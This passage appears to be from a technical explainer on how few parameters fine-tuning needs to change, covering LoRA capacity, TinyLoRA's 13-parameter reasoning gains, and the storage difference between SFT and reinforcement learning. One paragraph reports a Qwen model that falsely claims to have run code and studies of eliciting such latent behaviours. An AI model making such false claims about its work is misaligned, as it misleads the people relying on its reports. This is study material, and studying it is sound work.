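Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using task complexity to judge releases of model weights. If a model contains little information about a dangerous task, publishing its weights does little to make the task easier. But calculating that information requires the length of the shortest program that can do the task without the model, which nobody knows how to estimate well. It is also hard to show that a release is safe. Finding a short program that makes the model perform the task proves that the ability takes little added information to reach, but after a failed search, someone else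 may still find such a program.

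## How few parameters need to change

Training only a small set of parameters caps in advance how much information fine-tuning can add to a model, whereas EDL estimates afterwards how much the model absorbed. In 2025 and 2026, researchers trained a few dozen parameters or fewer and still found large gains. The models must therefore have needed very little new information, but finding it could still take a great deal of training.

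### How much an adapter can hold

Most of a language model's parameters are entries in large tables of numbers called weight matrices. Full fine-tuning can change every entry. LoRA, the usual kind of adapter, leaves a weight matrix $W$ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, which are the only parts that training changes:

$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

Here $\gamma$ is a fixed scaling factor. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. The smallest LoRA adapter has rank 1, which means $B$ is a single column and $A$ is a single row, so training sets only 8,192 numbers. Each further rank adds 8,192. The product of $B$ and $A$ still changes entries all over $W$, but only in patterns that those numbers can describe.

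*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured the storage capacity of LoRA adapters by training them to memorise random text. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so it contained exactly 704 bits, and earlier training could not help the model predict it. On a small model, LoRA adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning. Rank-1 adapters on two Qwen2.5 models stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per trained parameter, and these figures were still rising when training stopped.

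Pretraining did not increase the amount of arbitrary data an adapter could store. When training could also adjust the overall scale of the output, most adapters stored slightly more on a network of random weights than on a pretrained one. An adapter's capacity for arbitrary data therefore comes from its own parameters. To improve reasoning, however, it can also use what the frozen model has learned.

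Ordinary adapters have more than enough capacity for small datasets. According to *LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, and memorising typical training text takes roughly one bit per token. At 2 bits per parameter, the adapter could hold LIMA's 750,000 tokens eight times over. When SFT datasets were too large for an adapter, learning slowed but did not hit a fixed limit.

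Reinforcement learning needs even fewer trainable parameters, because marking an attempt right or wrong provides at most one bit of information. Thinking Machines Lab trained on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which provides at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter learned as well as full fine-tuning.

### Parameters chosen at random

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* went much further, training only a random selection of parameters. It measures success as the share of the gap recovered between a base model and a fully fine-tuned one:

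$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{base score}}{\text{full fine-tuning score} - \text{base score}}$$

Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap in performance between the base model and full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. If a base model scored 20% and full fine-tuning raised this to 80%, the score would be up to 50% in the first case and 77% in the second. The share recovered follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as more parameters are trained. This pattern held across several task types and model families.

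The 50% is the best result rather than a typical one, and the gap may reflect wrongly formatted answers as well as faulty reasoning. Still, 100 parameters at 16 bits each total only 1,600 bits. The study explains the result with a simplified picture in which the trained parameters encode how to reach knowledge the model already has.

Some behaviours can be trained by changing fewer parameters than others. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained randomly chosen fractions of an adapter's parameters for Gemma3-27b-it, a Google model that tends to express distress after several turns of conversation. Training 5% of the adapter on 450 examples of distressed answers made the model express distress about as strongly as training all of it did. Training the model to answer English questions in Greek, or to mention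 birds in nearly every sentence, took at least 25%. The exact threshold for distress is uncertain, because Gemma needed 15 to 25% in a separate comparison with other models.

The difference seems to be that Gemma already tended towards distress in some situations, since all three are behaviours by the definition used here and Gemma presumably knew enough Greek. A Qwen model gave a similar result. It was already known to claim falsely, with certain prompts, that it had run code. Training 5% of its adapter produced 64% of the effect that training the whole adapter had on this behaviour, but none of the effect for angry outbursts or recommending hard drugs. Training the whole adapter hid such differences because the model then learned the unfamiliar behaviours too.

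### Reasoning with 13 parameters

The best-known result of this kind comes from Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. Even a rank-1 LoRA adapter has millions of parameters in a large model, so they designed a smaller kind, TinyLoRA. It starts from the strongest patterns in each weight matrix, which a standard method called singular value decomposition finds, and adds random mixtures of them:

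$$W' = W + v_1 M_1 + v_2 M_2 + \dots + v_n M_n, \qquad M_j = U\Sigma P_j V^\top$$

The matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ describe the strongest patterns in $W$, and each $P_j$ is a random matrix that stays fixed, so each mixture $M_j$ is fixed too. Training sets only the $n$ numbers $v_1$ to $v_n$, which many layers can share. Changing one of these numbers adjusts many weights together. Thirteen of them, at 16 bits each, take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits.

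Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K's school maths problems, using either GRPO or SFT. When they trained only 13 parameters, GRPO raised accuracy to 91%, while SFT reached 83%. With 120 parameters, the scores were 95% and 84%. SFT worked best with at least a million trained parameters.

The paper gives two scores for the untrained model on the same test, 76% in its main comparison and 88.2% in a later table of results. The size of the improvement depends on which one is used as the starting point.

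| Untrained score | Change with GRPO, to 91% | Share of wrong answers removed | Change with SFT, to 83% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76% | +15 points | 63% | +7 points |
| 88.2% | +2.8 points | 24% | −5.2 points |

Using the higher starting score would shrink the gain from GRPO by four-fifths and turn the gain from SFT into a loss. But *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that score for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, before Alibaba fine-tuned it to follow instructions. The lower score, 76%, is therefore the better starting point for the 13-parameter experiment.

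But the 76% may also depend on how the researchers ran the test. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 75.1% for the same base model that Zeng's team tested, a difference of 13 points between the two teams' results. Differences in prompts or answer-checking could explain this. If so, some of a 15-point gain could come from adapting to one test's format, and that change might well fit in 26 bytes.

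Harder tests leave more room for improvement. The table shows averages over six tests, from school problems to AIME, after GRPO on harder problems.

| Model | Untrained | Smallest update | Larger update | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 37.1 (16 parameters) | 45.0 (252 parameters) | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 50.1 (13 parameters) | 53.2 (196 parameters) | 55.2 |

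For the larger model, 13 parameters seem to recover 66% of the gain from full training, and 196 recover 87%. But the scores of 40.3 and 55.2 again belong to the base version, so these percentages mix two starting points. If the Instruct version began above 40.3, the small updates achieved less than the table suggests. Zeng and colleagues list no 3-billion-parameter model, so the row for that size doesn't have this problem. There, 16 parameters recover 29% of the gain and 252 recover 80%. A few hundred parameters were enough for most of the improvement in both models, but the evidence that 13 are enough is weaker.

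The number of parameters needed also depends on the model family. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many as Llama models for the same performance, and Llama barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. They also suggest that the models already had the necessary knowledge and only had to change their style, for example by writing longer solutions. Similarly, a single direction in a model's internal representations largely controls whether it refuses requests.

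### Why demonstrations may need more room

Morris and colleagues propose that SFT needs more parameters than reinforcement learning because it weights every token of a demonstration equally. The model therefore has to store details of wording, such as beginning a solution with "First", along with anything useful about arithmetic. In reinforcement learning, updates to a feature that is equally common in right and wrong attempts cancel out over many attempts, while a feature that makes success more likely continues to be reinforced.

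In July 2026, Tan and colleagues measured the difference in storage directly. They trained the same rank-4 adapter on 2,000 three-digit additions, once with SFT and once with GRPO, and both reached about 94 to 96% accuracy. They compared how well each adapter compressed the answers it had trained on with how well it compressed answers to similar unseen problems. After they corrected for chance differences between the two sets, the SFT adapter had stored about 193 bits specific to its training examples and the GRPO adapter about 57.

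SFT stored about three times as much, which fits the explanation but does not settle it, because Morris and colleagues report that SFT needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger for equal performance. The difference in storage might be greater for long solutions, since the answer to an addition problem is short and has little wording to memorise, but nobody has measured this.

The same study tested SFT and reinforcement learning on secret codes planted in the training data, which the model could learn only from the target answers. SFT stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes, while GRPO, the reinforcement learning method, stored none. Even when a code appeared 64 times, at most ten of the 1,536 answers GRPO sampled for it were correct. GRPO never produced any of the eight-digit codes, so it never received a reward for one. Reinforcement learning stores little irrelevant detail, but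 it also fails to store needed facts that the model doesn't already tend to produce.

SFT with 13 parameters may also have scored poorly because the demonstrations came from the dataset, so the model had to imitate someone else's way of writing. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) trained TinyLoRA adapters by on-policy distillation, which gives feedback on each token of the model's own attempts. On mathematics, this achieved about 10% more reward than GRPO-style training of the same adapter for the same number of steps. Detailed feedback can therefore work well in a tiny adapter, at least when it concerns the model's own writing.

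### A small change can be expensive to find

Fine-tuning can make a small final change to the model, use a small dataset, or take little compute. These properties are easy to confuse, but each can hold without the others.

| Experiment | Trained parameters | Problems | What it took to find the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLoRA on school problems (Morris and colleagues) | 13 | 7,500 | About 90,000 attempts per run |
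| Rank-1 adapter (Thinking Machines Lab) | 3 million | About 10,000 | About 320,000 attempts |
| Copy of a trained model (Akgül and colleagues) | 0.27–0.49% of the model | 100 | A full reinforcement learning run, then copying |
| ReasonMaxxer (Akgül and colleagues) | A rank-32 adapter | 150 sampled, 50 used | 3,000 attempts |

In the 13-parameter run, the model attempted each of 7,500 problems four times in each of three passes, so training an update of 26 bytes took 90,000 attempts. The researchers tried seven learning rates with three random seeds each, which comes to about 1.9 million attempts for each size of update if every run was completed.

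A short description can take a long time to find because luck affects the result of each attempt. Suppose a model solves 80% of problems with one setting of the 13 numbers and 81% with another. Telling the settings apart by counting successes, with a difference of two standard errors, would take about 12,800 attempts with each. Reinforcement learning is more efficient than testing settings one by one because it works out which direction to move each number, but it still has to average out the luck in individual attempts.

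Training fewer parameters doesn't reduce the computation needed to generate the attempts used in training, since the whole model still has to run. Thinking Machines Lab calculates that a LoRA update takes slightly more than two-thirds as much computation as an update to all the parameters. LoRA avoids calculating changes to the original weights, but the model still has to process the text and pass error signals back through its layers.

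A small final change does provide one guarantee, however expensive it was to find: it leaves little room for memorising the training problems. Zhu and colleagues prove a limit on how far accuracy on new problems of the same kind can fall below accuracy on the training problems. With enough attempts per problem, the limit is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + 2\ln C + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

Here $C$ is the size of the update in bits, $m$ is the number of training problems, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. For a 208-bit update, 7,500 problems and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives about 10 percentage points. For a 3-million-parameter adapter at 16 bits per parameter, it gives more than 100 points, which guarantees nothing.

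The formula doesn't depend on how training found the update, so Zhu and colleagues first trained a rank-64 adapter with reinforcement learning, then distilled the result into TinyLoRA, a smaller adapter, and rounded its parameters to five possible values. The final update was on average 14,796 times more compressible and kept 84 to 97% of the larger adapter's accuracy. Training TinyLoRA directly gave guaranteed accuracies that were 15% lower on average, so a good small update was easier to find by training a larger one first.

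Copying an existing improvement needs much less data than discovering it. Akgül and colleagues took four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning, and trained a rank-32 adapter on each earlier model to match the later one's token probabilities. With the later model's solutions to only 100 randomly chosen problems as training data, each adapted model matched the later model's accuracy on MATH500 and GSM8K. This is good evidence that the change was simple enough to fit in a small part of the model. But reinforcement learning had already found the improvement, and the later model's token probabilities provided far more information than 100 right-or-wrong verdicts. Even 0.27% of a 7-billion-parameter model is about 19 million parameters, over a million times as many as 13.

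Fully trained models show a similar pattern. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) took the change that reinforcement learning had made to each weight matrix, kept only its strongest rank-1 part, and rescaled that part to the original strength. This preserved about 99% of the trained models' reasoning performance. The changes from SFT and distillation were 10 to 100 times larger and needed more ranks. The rank-1 part also grew so steadily during reinforcement learning that the researchers could predict its later values from early training. Predicting the rest of a run made training up to 2.5 times faster, though this speedup is far smaller than the reduction from the full change to its rank-1 part.

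A search that takes little compute does seem possible in some cases. Akgül and colleagues' second method, ReasonMaxxer, samples 20 attempts at each of 150 problems and keeps 50 problems that the model solves in only some attempts. It then trains an adapter once on the attempts at those 50 problems, without generating new ones. Where the original model's next-token prediction was uncertain, training favours the tokens chosen in correct attempts over those chosen in incorrect ones. Elsewhere, it keeps the model close to its original predictions.

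This raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on six mathematics tests from 35.1% to 47.2% and cost about $5. Two publicly released models trained from the same base with reinforcement learning scored 41.0% and 48.5%, at estimated costs of $600 and $6,300. The comparison may be unfair to the $600 model, because Zeng's team, which developed it, reported an average of 55.2% under different test conditions.

ReasonMaxxer still learns from whether each attempt is right or wrong, and it weights attempts with GRPO's advantage formula. Training Qwen2.5-1.5B only on its right attempts raised its MATH500 score from 29.8% to 39.8%, while including the wrong attempts raised it to 50.2%. The savings come from reusing a small batch of attempts, which works only if the batch includes some right ones.
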